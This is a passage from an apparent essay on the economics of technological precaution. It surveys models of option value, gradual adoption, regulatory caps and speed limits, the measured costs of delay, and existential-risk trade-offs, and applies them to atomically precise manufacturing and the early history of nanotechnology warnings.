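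Expecting better information has two opposing effects on how much people hold back now. People who know they will be able to adjust to new information expect to be better off later, which gives them less reason to make sacrifices now. But they will also use a lot of the good if the news is reassuring, so their exposure to the remaining risk will vary more. Prudent people prepare for a more variable future by holding back now, just as they save more when their income is uncertain.

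Which effect is stronger depends on how much people dislike risk. Economists measure this by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is the η in Weitzman's calculations. If a person's coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, expecting better science justifies more precaution now only when the coefficient is below 1. Someone with a coefficient of 1 wouldn't mind whether she took or refused a coin toss that would either double or halve her consumption. Someone with a lower coefficient would take the bet. Most people probably wouldn't, which suggests that their coefficients are at least 1, and Weitzman's illustration used 2. With a coefficient of 2, expecting better science would be a reason to use more of the suspect good now, as long as people could reverse the decision later.

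Gollier and colleagues reported that estimates of the coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to settle the matter. Their more general condition is that prudence (how strongly people save against an uncertain future) must be more than twice risk aversion. Outside one standard family of preferences, even this condition is not enough, because the answer also depends on the kind of risk.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. In one numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, improving the information from useless to fairly good cut people's first-period use from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, use fell below 2. With a coefficient of 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better information sometimes raised use and sometimes lowered it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options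 open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

A government that wants to delay a step because scientists will know more in ten years also has to show that the step is hard to reverse, or that its citizens' attitude to risk supports waiting. Gollier and Treich say in *Precautionary principle* that restraint might also be justified if people dislike not knowing the probabilities. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to keep out foreign competitors.

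### Learning by waiting

The two-period example treats adoption as a single decision, but a technology such as AI spreads through an economy one industry at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast this should happen. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

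Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen. As long as none has happened, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. If it would take 20 years on average, λ is 0.05 per year. Each quiet year is weak evidence that no disaster is coming, so μ, the believed probability that one is, falls. It falls slowly when μ is close to 1, because someone almost certain of disaster will attribute a quiet year to luck, and when μ is close to 0, because it has little room left to fall. With λ at 0.05, a belief of 20% drops to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

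A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected cost of getting trapped, and it has four parts:

- μλ is the chance per year that a disaster happens.
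- η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back.
- Q_O/(ρ − g_O) is the present value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, where g_O is its growth rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.
- (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) is the present value of the damage, beyond what the new technology still produces. Here δ measures the damage in that sector and g_N is the new technology's growth rate.

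Adoption starts slowly because the gain is smallest and the fear of disaster is greatest at first. Over time, the new technology's advantage grows and μ falls, so the safest sectors switch first, followed by more dangerous ones. Adoption then speeds up because the damage people should be willing to risk is roughly proportional to 1/μ. When μ falls from 4% to 2%, sectors with about twice as much net damage at stake become worth switching.

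Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with figures loosely based on AI. The two technologies start out equally good, the old one grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The chance of a disaster is 20%, each sector has a 50% chance of being trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Putting their figures into the condition above gives the share of sectors that should have switched by each date.

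| Years without a disaster | Belief in a disaster | Share adopted at 2.6% growth | Share adopted at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology becomes useful sooner, so it is slightly ahead after 20 years, but then it falls far behind, partly because damage grows along with the technology. In a sector where damage is three times output, the net damage from being trapped equals about 140 years of output at 2.6% growth and 1,000 years at 3.8%. A higher growth rate also puts more of a technology's value far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of that value, while a disaster could lose all of it.

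This is the model's most surprising result, and it is fragile. The term ρ − g_N is only 0.2% for the faster technology, so a small change in the discount rate makes a large difference. At a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, full adoption would take about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, and the faster technology would be ahead throughout. The result also requires damage to be larger than the technology's output. If damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth calls for faster adoption, as most people would expect. The finding that adoption should be gradual is much more robust.

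Private firms would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might harm democracy badly but be profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax on each sector could correct this if the regulator knew how dangerous each one was. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and leave the rest alone. In the model, some version of this policy is always better than doing nothing.

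All of this assumes that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed however widely they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave for future work the case where people learn from early use.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024) took up that case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, a harm can be discovered in the first period only if some of the economy adopts the technology. The chance of discovery equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so if half the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 50% chance that the harm is discovered.

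Suppose first that people can reverse adoption. Full adoption brings benefits of 10 a year, and a harmful technology also does damage of 70 a year, starting immediately. Without any chance to learn, a society should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 10/70, or about 14%. With learning by doing, full adoption reveals the truth after a year, and the society then drops the technology if it is harmful. If μ is the probability of harm and there is no discounting, adopting now is worth

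10 − 70μ + 10(1 − μ) = 20 − 80μ

This is positive as long as μ is below 25%. (The threshold in the draft Gans presented in April 2024 has a sign error, so the 25% comes from his payoff function.) At 20%, the society expects to lose 4 in the first year but gain 8 in the second. It should therefore adopt a technology that it expects to be harmful on average, because using it is the only way to find out whether it is harmful.

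The table gives Gans's results for how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who thinks the benefits outweigh the expected damage.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

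In one case, pessimists adopt the technology faster because they would otherwise not adopt it at all. If they are only slightly pessimistic, a partial rollout may be worth the expected harm because it could show that the technology is safe.

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about AI than about how harms come to light, which varies by harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, where the test resembles the real use. Such tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

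His assumption also makes small trials less valuable. In the example at the start of this section, a trial at one-tenth scale was certain to reveal the truth. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a harm, finding none provides little reassurance, and the society should not expand the trial afterwards. The trial is then worth 0.6 instead of 7.8. The best choice would be to adopt at about 92% of full scale, which is worth 6.1, barely more than adopting fully. A small trial is valuable when it reveals a lot relative to the damage it could do, as a drug trial with a few thousand patients often does. But a trial of a new weapon by one small army would reveal little about what happens when every army has it.

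Gans suggests two other ways to prepare for harms that show up late. Governments can invest in limiting the damage, for example through cybersecurity, which reduces the need to learn by doing. They can also fund alternative designs, so there is something to switch to. His cautionary example is nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs over others that might have been safer and more efficient.

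### Caps and speed limits

In both models, everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice, the company developing a technology usually knows more than the regulator, and it often wants to go further than the public would like. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. They looked for the rule that gives the regulator the best expected result under the least favourable kind of learning.

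They found that a simple rule achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops the technology freely up to a hard cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level she expects to be best for the developer and society together, based on what she knows at the start.

The developer is free to continue or stop below the cap so that it can respond to bad news. If a developer who is more eager to continue than the regulator decides to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each step could lead the developer to stop to save money when the regulator would have preferred it to continue.

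The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the developer is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. Suppose that each step of development gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also loses a hundredth of the square of the number of steps. A developer who is 51% sure of safety expects to gain 0.02 per step and will keep going for as long as it can. Society would prefer to stop after two steps, because after 100 the developer expects to have gained 2 but society expects to have lost 47.

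When there is no cap, the worst kind of learning can look reassuring at the time. The developer learns nothing for a while. After that, it would hear of any disaster, and each step without one makes it slightly more confident, just enough to take the next. This is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic from engineered microbes. Without a cap, or with only a constant tax on each step, society's expected loss can grow without limit.

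A permanent cap would also block safe technologies. If the regulator is learning too, the best rule is to move the cap when her own beliefs change, not when the developer says it has become more confident, since a developer who was only slightly optimistic would say the same. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had tried something similar for financial technology through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products within set limits.

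In the 2024 model, the developer learns mainly by developing the technology further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines this learning by doing with learning by waiting. The best rule is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and changes as new information arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the speed she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

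This gives the best worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever the developer learns and for a wide range of developers that are more willing to gamble than society is. The main idea of the proof is that a developer that grows the technology more slowly than the limit allows has either learned something bad or wants to keep its options open. Because the developer wants growth more than society does, its reasons for slowing down are good reasons for society too.

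Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee, provided that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later, whatever has happened in the meantime. Many rules are not time-consistent. For example, a regulator might threaten a harsh penalty and then prefer to waive it, and a developer who expected this would ignore the threat. Time consistency matters in politics because a government can rarely bind the next one.

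A speed limit can also give people time to develop defences, such as vaccines or new laws. The results still hold if a harmful technology may become safe over time, as long as wider use doesn't make that easier.

These are guarantees about the worst case, so a regulator who had a good idea of what the developer would learn might do better with another rule. The 2026 paper also leaves open what the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

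### Applying the models to APM

All of these models make two assumptions that are not true of APM: that people know how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, and that the technology exists or developers can expand it in measurable steps.

The lack of a working nanofactory matters most for Acemoglu and Lensman's result. In their model, a year without a disaster is evidence of safety only because a disaster could have happened. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so the forty years without a disaster since *Engines of Creation* are not evidence that nanofactories would be safe, and nobody can learn by using one. For now, people can learn only from calculations, such as Freitas's heat limit, or from experiments on simpler machines.

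The basic option-value argument depends less on knowing the payoffs. In the two-period example, if waiting reveals the truth, it beats adopting whenever the expected loss is greater than one year's gain. The loss was 60, but any loss above 50 would have given the same answer. A planner only has to know whether the loss is above that threshold, not its exact size. For a technology that might produce weapons worse than nuclear ones, many people would be willing to make that judgement.

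Unawareness is harder to deal with, because waiting helps only if someone discovers the unforeseen harm in time. A small trial of chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer, and engineers could reasonably have concluded that the chemicals were safe.

The option-value argument gives little support to restraint today. Nobody can adopt APM yet, so the world is already waiting. A ban on protein design or DNA nanotechnology would give up the benefits of those fields to keep open a choice that will probably stay open anyway. The argument becomes stronger as a working factory gets closer. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat knowledge as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. The first design for a factory that can copy itself might be irreversible in the same way. But a cap on research needs a measurable quantity to limit. For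 AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of computing operations used to train a model. APM has no equivalent, because the relevant work is spread across many fields and most of it has other purposes.

Once a factory existed, regulators could measure, for example, the total mass of machinery that can copy itself. That total would be well suited to a legal limit on how fast it grows. If the law let it double only once a year instead of every three days, a thousandfold increase would take ten years instead of a month, which would leave time to learn and to build defences. But the limit would be hard to enforce on machinery that can grow so fast, because inspectors would need to find violations within weeks.

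The usefulness of a trial depends on the harm. Researchers could test in a sealed laboratory whether a machine can feed itself on living matter, although they would have to be very sure of the seal. But they could learn what happens when thousands of people own factories that can make weapons only once people own them, and the harm may then be irreversible, because the design is a data file that anyone can copy. Under Gans's model, some pessimists could still start small and learn. But he assumes that damage is proportional to the scale of use, and one misused factory could do far more than its share. If the first sign of harm could be a catastrophe, learning by doing is too dangerous at any scale.

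The strongest lesson for early work comes from the adaptive rules, which give another reason to train experts before the technology exists. Regulators need to understand the technology to judge when the evidence supports raising or lowering the limit. Otherwise they have to leave it where it is or trust the developer, and the limit exists because the developer may be too optimistic. If experts aren't trained in advance, they will spend the early years of any speed limit on training instead of on learning about the machines.

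## What delay costs

A society that delays a technology while it studies the harms also delays the benefits. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that such delay often makes people less safe.

He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, usually by controlling what people may try. Resilience means that many people try things, some attempts end badly, and everyone learns how to recover and do better.

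Wildavsky preferred resilience partly because the same things bring both safety and harm. A new drug may cure some patients and poison others, and doctors can't learn how many it will cure or poison without giving it to people. A regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial is demanding evidence that only a trial can provide. Wildavsky called this demand "trial without error". Delay also prolongs older dangers. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of Wildavsky's book, points out that people who block nuclear power get more coal smoke, and that expensive airline precautions put more travellers on the roads.

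Wealth also protects people. In an Econlib encyclopedia article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Rich societies also have more of what helps in any emergency, including those nobody predicted, such as knowledge, organisation, energy and communications. Rules that slow growth may therefore weaken a society's defence against unexpected dangers.

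Health generally rises with income, but this doesn't show that each further rise in income improves health. Katzman, in a review of *Searching for Safety*, noted that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, added that scientists discovered many hazards by careful monitoring, and that public health might have improved less if governments had waited for harm before acting. Some of the safety that Wildavsky credited to trial and error came from anticipation.

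### Two principles for innovators

The philosopher Max More turned a similar outlook into a decision rule. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. It gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and considers a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. Decision makers must count lost opportunities as fully as direct damage and set a date to reconsider. A commentary on Econlib (2007) identified opportunity cost as the underlying idea, since progress that people never see is as much a loss as visible damage.

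More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* credited discussions at a 2004 summit. Robert Freitas, who had calculated how fast grey goo could spread, was a keynote participant there. So at least one person who took that danger seriously also helped look for an alternative to the precautionary principle.

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He allowed exceptions for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

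Both rules work well for a new app or a delivery drone, but for APM the burden of proof decides the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. More's rule permits APM because nobody can show that a machine not yet built will probably cause a disaster. A strong precautionary principle forbids it, since nobody can show that it is safe either. Under Thierer's exception, a danger from self-copying factories might not count as immediate until the first factory worked, when a government might have only weeks to respond.

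### Errors that nobody can learn from

Wildavsky knew his argument had a limit. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, a 1978 essay in Public Interest, he and a co-author wrote that when a slight error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But they also warned that the possible nightmares may be limitless, so a government that tried to prevent them all would never finish.

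In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he expected prevention to do more harm than good. Both are missing for most of the dangers of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), so by his rule, resilience, or recovering from harm after it occurs, is the better strategy. That is sensible for a danger that arrives as a series of small accidents, but it fails if the first accident doesn't leave survivors with enough to rebuild.

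Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that the parts of a system must take risks for the whole to stay safe, as when some firms fail and others in the economy learn from them. Short points out that, by Wildavsky's own account, backups help only if one part can fail without bringing down the others. That condition holds for a badly designed nanofactory that wrecks its own workshop, but not for a machine that escapes and copies itself or a weapon design that spreads as a data file.

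Short also thought that Wildavsky relied too much on experience and too little on theory. Better basic science can reveal a danger before anyone runs the trial. This matters for a technology that hasn't been built, because learning by doing isn't yet possible.

### Measured costs

Economists have estimated what delay cost in several cases. The cases differ in how much the restraint relied on guesses about the future, which affects what the estimates imply for APM.

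The best-designed study concerns medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the material. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers.

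Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used this shock to measure the effect on invention. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because demand for those had fallen for other reasons. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American implant patents also fell relative to foreign ones, which suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline, since foreign firms could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

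The missing devices cost an estimated $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from safer products. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers who took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. It didn't rise above its normal level after that, so the lost inventions were probably not just postponed.

This was a response to known harm, since the jaw implants had failed. But it hurt makers of heart valves and pacemakers whose products had not failed. Fear of one product can therefore hold back others that share its suppliers. This is relevant to APM because its possible precursors share tools and materials with much of chemistry and biology.

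The result doesn't mean that liability usually stifles invention. Galasso and Luo report that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that higher liability went with more research or more patents on average, perhaps because firms worked on safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that lawsuits reduced new product introductions, but it found no slowdown in the firms' patenting, and the lawsuits seemed to lead to safer devices.

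Drug regulation is a more familiar example of delay. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and use the money to review new drugs faster. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that getting drugs to patients earlier saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons was, by their estimate, at most about 56,000 years of life, or two-fifths of their lowest estimate of the gain.

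The study converted economic gains into life-years rather than counting patients who survived, so its figures are less concrete than they look. The delay was also partly speculative, since regulators held up each drug before anyone knew whether it was harmful. They did so because earlier drugs, such as thalidomide, had done terrible damage. The study also measures the losses from slow review, not from testing, because the fees paid for more reviewers and left the requirement to prove safety in place.

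### Golden Rice

The case of Golden Rice is closer to the early restraint that people propose for APM, because no one had shown that the rice harmed anybody. Scientists engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The first version appeared in 2000, and opponents of genetically modified crops campaigned against it.

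Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. They treated approval as hard to reverse, which gives waiting an option value, and calculated that waiting would make sense only if the government put the costs of approval at $199 million a year or more. They inferred this figure by assuming the government had acted rationally, not by measuring actual harm, and interpreted it as a sign of the opponents' power.

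The main weakness is the assumption that farmers could have been growing the rice all that time. The 2000 version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had trouble with yields. In 2017, Indian researchers reported that the inserted genes in one leading line had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, which left the plants stunted and pale. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover concluded that the rice was not ready more because of such problems than because of activists. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed regulation for most of the delay. Strict rules on field trials may also have made the faults slower to find.

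The opposition very probably led to deaths, but nobody knows how many of the 1.4 million life-years to attribute to it. Of these three cases, the harm from delay is least certain in the one where restraint was most speculative. An estimate for APM would be even weaker, because it would have to assume when the technology would have arrived without the delay.

### Bans and liability

If a technology's harms appear only in use, making developers pay for damage may preserve more value than banning the technology in advance. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compared such policies in a model with two rival technologies, either of which might turn out to be harmful. A regulator can put more research into the leading technology, instead of funding the less developed one as a fallback, until the leader is worth using despite the harm. Suppose each improvement adds 10 to the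 leader's value, and any harm is 15. After one improvement a harmful version is worth −5, but after two it is worth 5. A ban after the first improvement would give up the chance to reach that positive value.

Gans found that liability often works better than a ban, because developers who expect to pay for harm take it into account in their decisions. The implant cases show how this can go wrong when a wealthy supplier has to pay. Liability also requires someone who can pay and a court that can make them. No company could compensate the world for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers far too little reason to be careful about the worst dangers.

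### Astronomical waste

Delay could forfeit an enormous number of lives over the long-term future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many. He assumed that people could eventually settle the local supercluster of galaxies, which he took to have about 10¹³ stars. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, the energy of each star might power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time, and every century of delay would forfeit about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom's far more cautious figure of 10²³ biological humans still implies a loss of about 30 trillion century-long lives for every second of delay.

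Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any plausible delay in settling them would lose only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

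The ranking assumes that people who might never exist count as much as people alive today, and that lives in the distant future get full weight. The table shows how the ranking changes without those assumptions. The first row is Bostrom's result, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Whose lives count | Delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years, equally | 10 million years |
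| The same people, but with value discounted by 1% a year | About 1 year |
| Only people now alive, if the technology would give them extremely long lives | About 16 months |
| Only people now alive, if it would make their ordinary lives 10% better | About 4 years |

The third row follows from the death rate. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so a one-year delay deprives that share of the long life they would have had. A sixteen-month delay does the same to 1%, which equals the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk. In the last row, extinction would take about 40 years from each person, so cutting the risk by one point saves an average of 0.4 years per person. Each year of delay takes away a tenth of a year per person, so a four-year delay would cancel that gain.

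Bostrom thought that someone who held this narrower view should regard extinction as a very serious problem but not one that outweighs all others, and should care a good deal about speed if people now alive might live to enjoy the benefits. The argument against restraint is therefore much stronger for those who count only people now alive.

Even on Bostrom's view, restraint has no value in itself. A delay that leaves the danger just as large only postpones the benefits. Supporters of a moratorium on APM would have to show that the extra years would lead to better safeguards, or that the world would be safer without APM in the meantime.

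### How much risk extra wealth can justify

The economist Charles Jones took up the choice between growth and survival in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep the income they have reached. They should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, so g/δ is 10. v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, which is less than 10, so people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, v rises, because another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to another purchase. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

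| Coefficient | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop within five years. If the yearly risk were above about 1.7%, they should never start with either coefficient, because g/δ would already be below 6.

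Longer lives justify much more risk than extra goods do, because an extra year of healthy life doesn't lose value the way new purchases do for someone who already has plenty. Someone who cared only about how long she lived, and expected to live another 40 years, should accept up to a 50% chance of dying now if surviving meant she was certain to live another 80. Jones found that people may reasonably accept far larger risks from AI if it also cures diseases. By the same reasoning, the cell-sized medical devices that people hope for from APM would justify more risk than cheaper goods would. But Jones's main calculation includes only people alive at the time. Giving weight to later generations makes extinction worse and reduces the acceptable risk.

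### When faster growth reduces risk

Jones assumed that each year of growth brings a fixed danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth can lower the total danger even if it raises the danger in the short run.

One reason slower development can increase the risk of catastrophe is that people spend more time at each stage of technology. Suppose a society has to pass through a stage in which weapons are powerful and defences are poor, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster development shortens it to 50 years, the risk is about 4.9%.

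The other reason is that richer people buy more safety. An extra purchase matters less to them, and they have more to lose. With Jones's figures and a coefficient of 2, people twice as rich would give up more than four times as much to avoid the same small risk of death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed that under a wide range of conditions, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls as societies spend more on protection. Faster growth brings the safer period closer. This is a more exact version of Wildavsky's claim that wealth protects people, and it also covers catastrophes that nobody could learn from.

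Faster development doesn't reduce total risk if the danger lies in taking each new step, such as running an experiment for the first time. A hundred steps with a 0.1% risk each carry a total risk of about 9.5%, however quickly people take them. If hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to about 18%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase total risk when it makes development itself dangerous enough, or when governments handle safety badly enough.

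APM could involve both kinds of danger. Switching on the first self-copying machine is a one-time danger, which more time to check the design would help reduce. A world in which many people own weapon-making factories is a continuing danger, and faster progress might end it sooner by bringing better defences. But the model assumes that later technology makes protection possible. If attack always remained easier than defence, a society could pass quickly through the early stages without reaching a safer one.

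### Science with a biological danger

Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, asked in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2024) whether science is still worth speeding up if it also helps people make engineered pandemics. He imagined pausing all science for a year. People would lose a year's progress in income and health, but they would also gain the dangerous biological abilities later.

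To estimate the danger, Clancy used forecasts from a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. The median specialist gave about a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.01%. Clancy found that the returns to science were strongly positive, even with more frequent and deadlier pandemics, if he set aside the chance that civilisation ends. Once he included that chance, the result depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued the long-run future.

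Spread evenly over the period to 2100, the specialists' 1% is roughly 0.013% a year. If extinction would take 40 years of life from each living person, avoiding a year of this risk is worth about two days of life per person. On the superforecasters' figure, it is worth less than half an hour. If a year of science adds even a week to the average life, people now alive would lose more than they gain from pausing it, on either forecast. If we also count all future generations, the loss from extinction could be millions of times greater, and a risk of one in 10,000 could outweigh everything else.

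A pause on all science would also give up more benefits than almost any other form of restraint. A rule that covered only the few experiments most useful to an attacker would give up far fewer, if someone could identify those experiments beforehand. Biologists can name some of them in their own field, but nobody can yet list them for APM.

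## Whether early warnings slowed nanotechnology

No government has banned research on atomically precise manufacturing (APM), so if early warnings delayed it, they did so by frightening funders or damaging its reputation. Some of its supporters argue that the delay was long, because stories about grey goo alarmed the people who ran American nanotechnology funding, who then kept APM out of the programme it had inspired. If they are right, a warning can slow research almost as much as a ban.

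*Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, estimates that getting mature nanotechnology one year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars, even if it had only a 1% chance of doubling the world's output. The estimate leaves out possible harms, so it doesn't show that any delay was bad on balance.

Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, have a separate history. Most warnings about them came after companies had started making and selling them, so scientists could test whether the warnings were true.

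### From *Engines of Creation* to the 2003 Act

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler promised cheap goods and cures for almost any disease, but he also included a long section on dangers. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, he predicted assemblers within 30 years, or by 2016.

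The warning reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated it in the magazine Wired (Joy 2000). Joy had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, after a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He now thought that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and that a laboratory accident with self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth.

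Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that scientists should give up research on self-replicating technologies altogether. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response.

That same year, President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies. Congress gave it about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. An early planning document said the essence of the field was working "atom by atom" to create large structures, which sounds much like APM. Once the programme began, its managers adopted the much broader official definition based on size, so researchers could get nanotechnology money for ultrafine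 powders and nanotubes made in bulk.

Meanwhile, public alarm grew. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, published in November 2002, was about a swarm of runaway nanomachines. In January 2003 the ETC Group, an organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, published an 80-page report called *The Big Down*. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group wanted to shut down all research and development on molecular manufacturing and suspend commercial production of new nanomaterials.

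The group's case against nanomaterials was more concrete. In *Size Matters!* (2003), it objected that companies were scaling up production of nanoparticles even though no government in Europe or North America seemed to have rules to protect workers or consumers from them. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the dangers of APM, thought a complete moratorium went too far. In a statement on Nanotechnology Now, it argued that a worldwide shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would drive the research underground and could create a dangerous black market.

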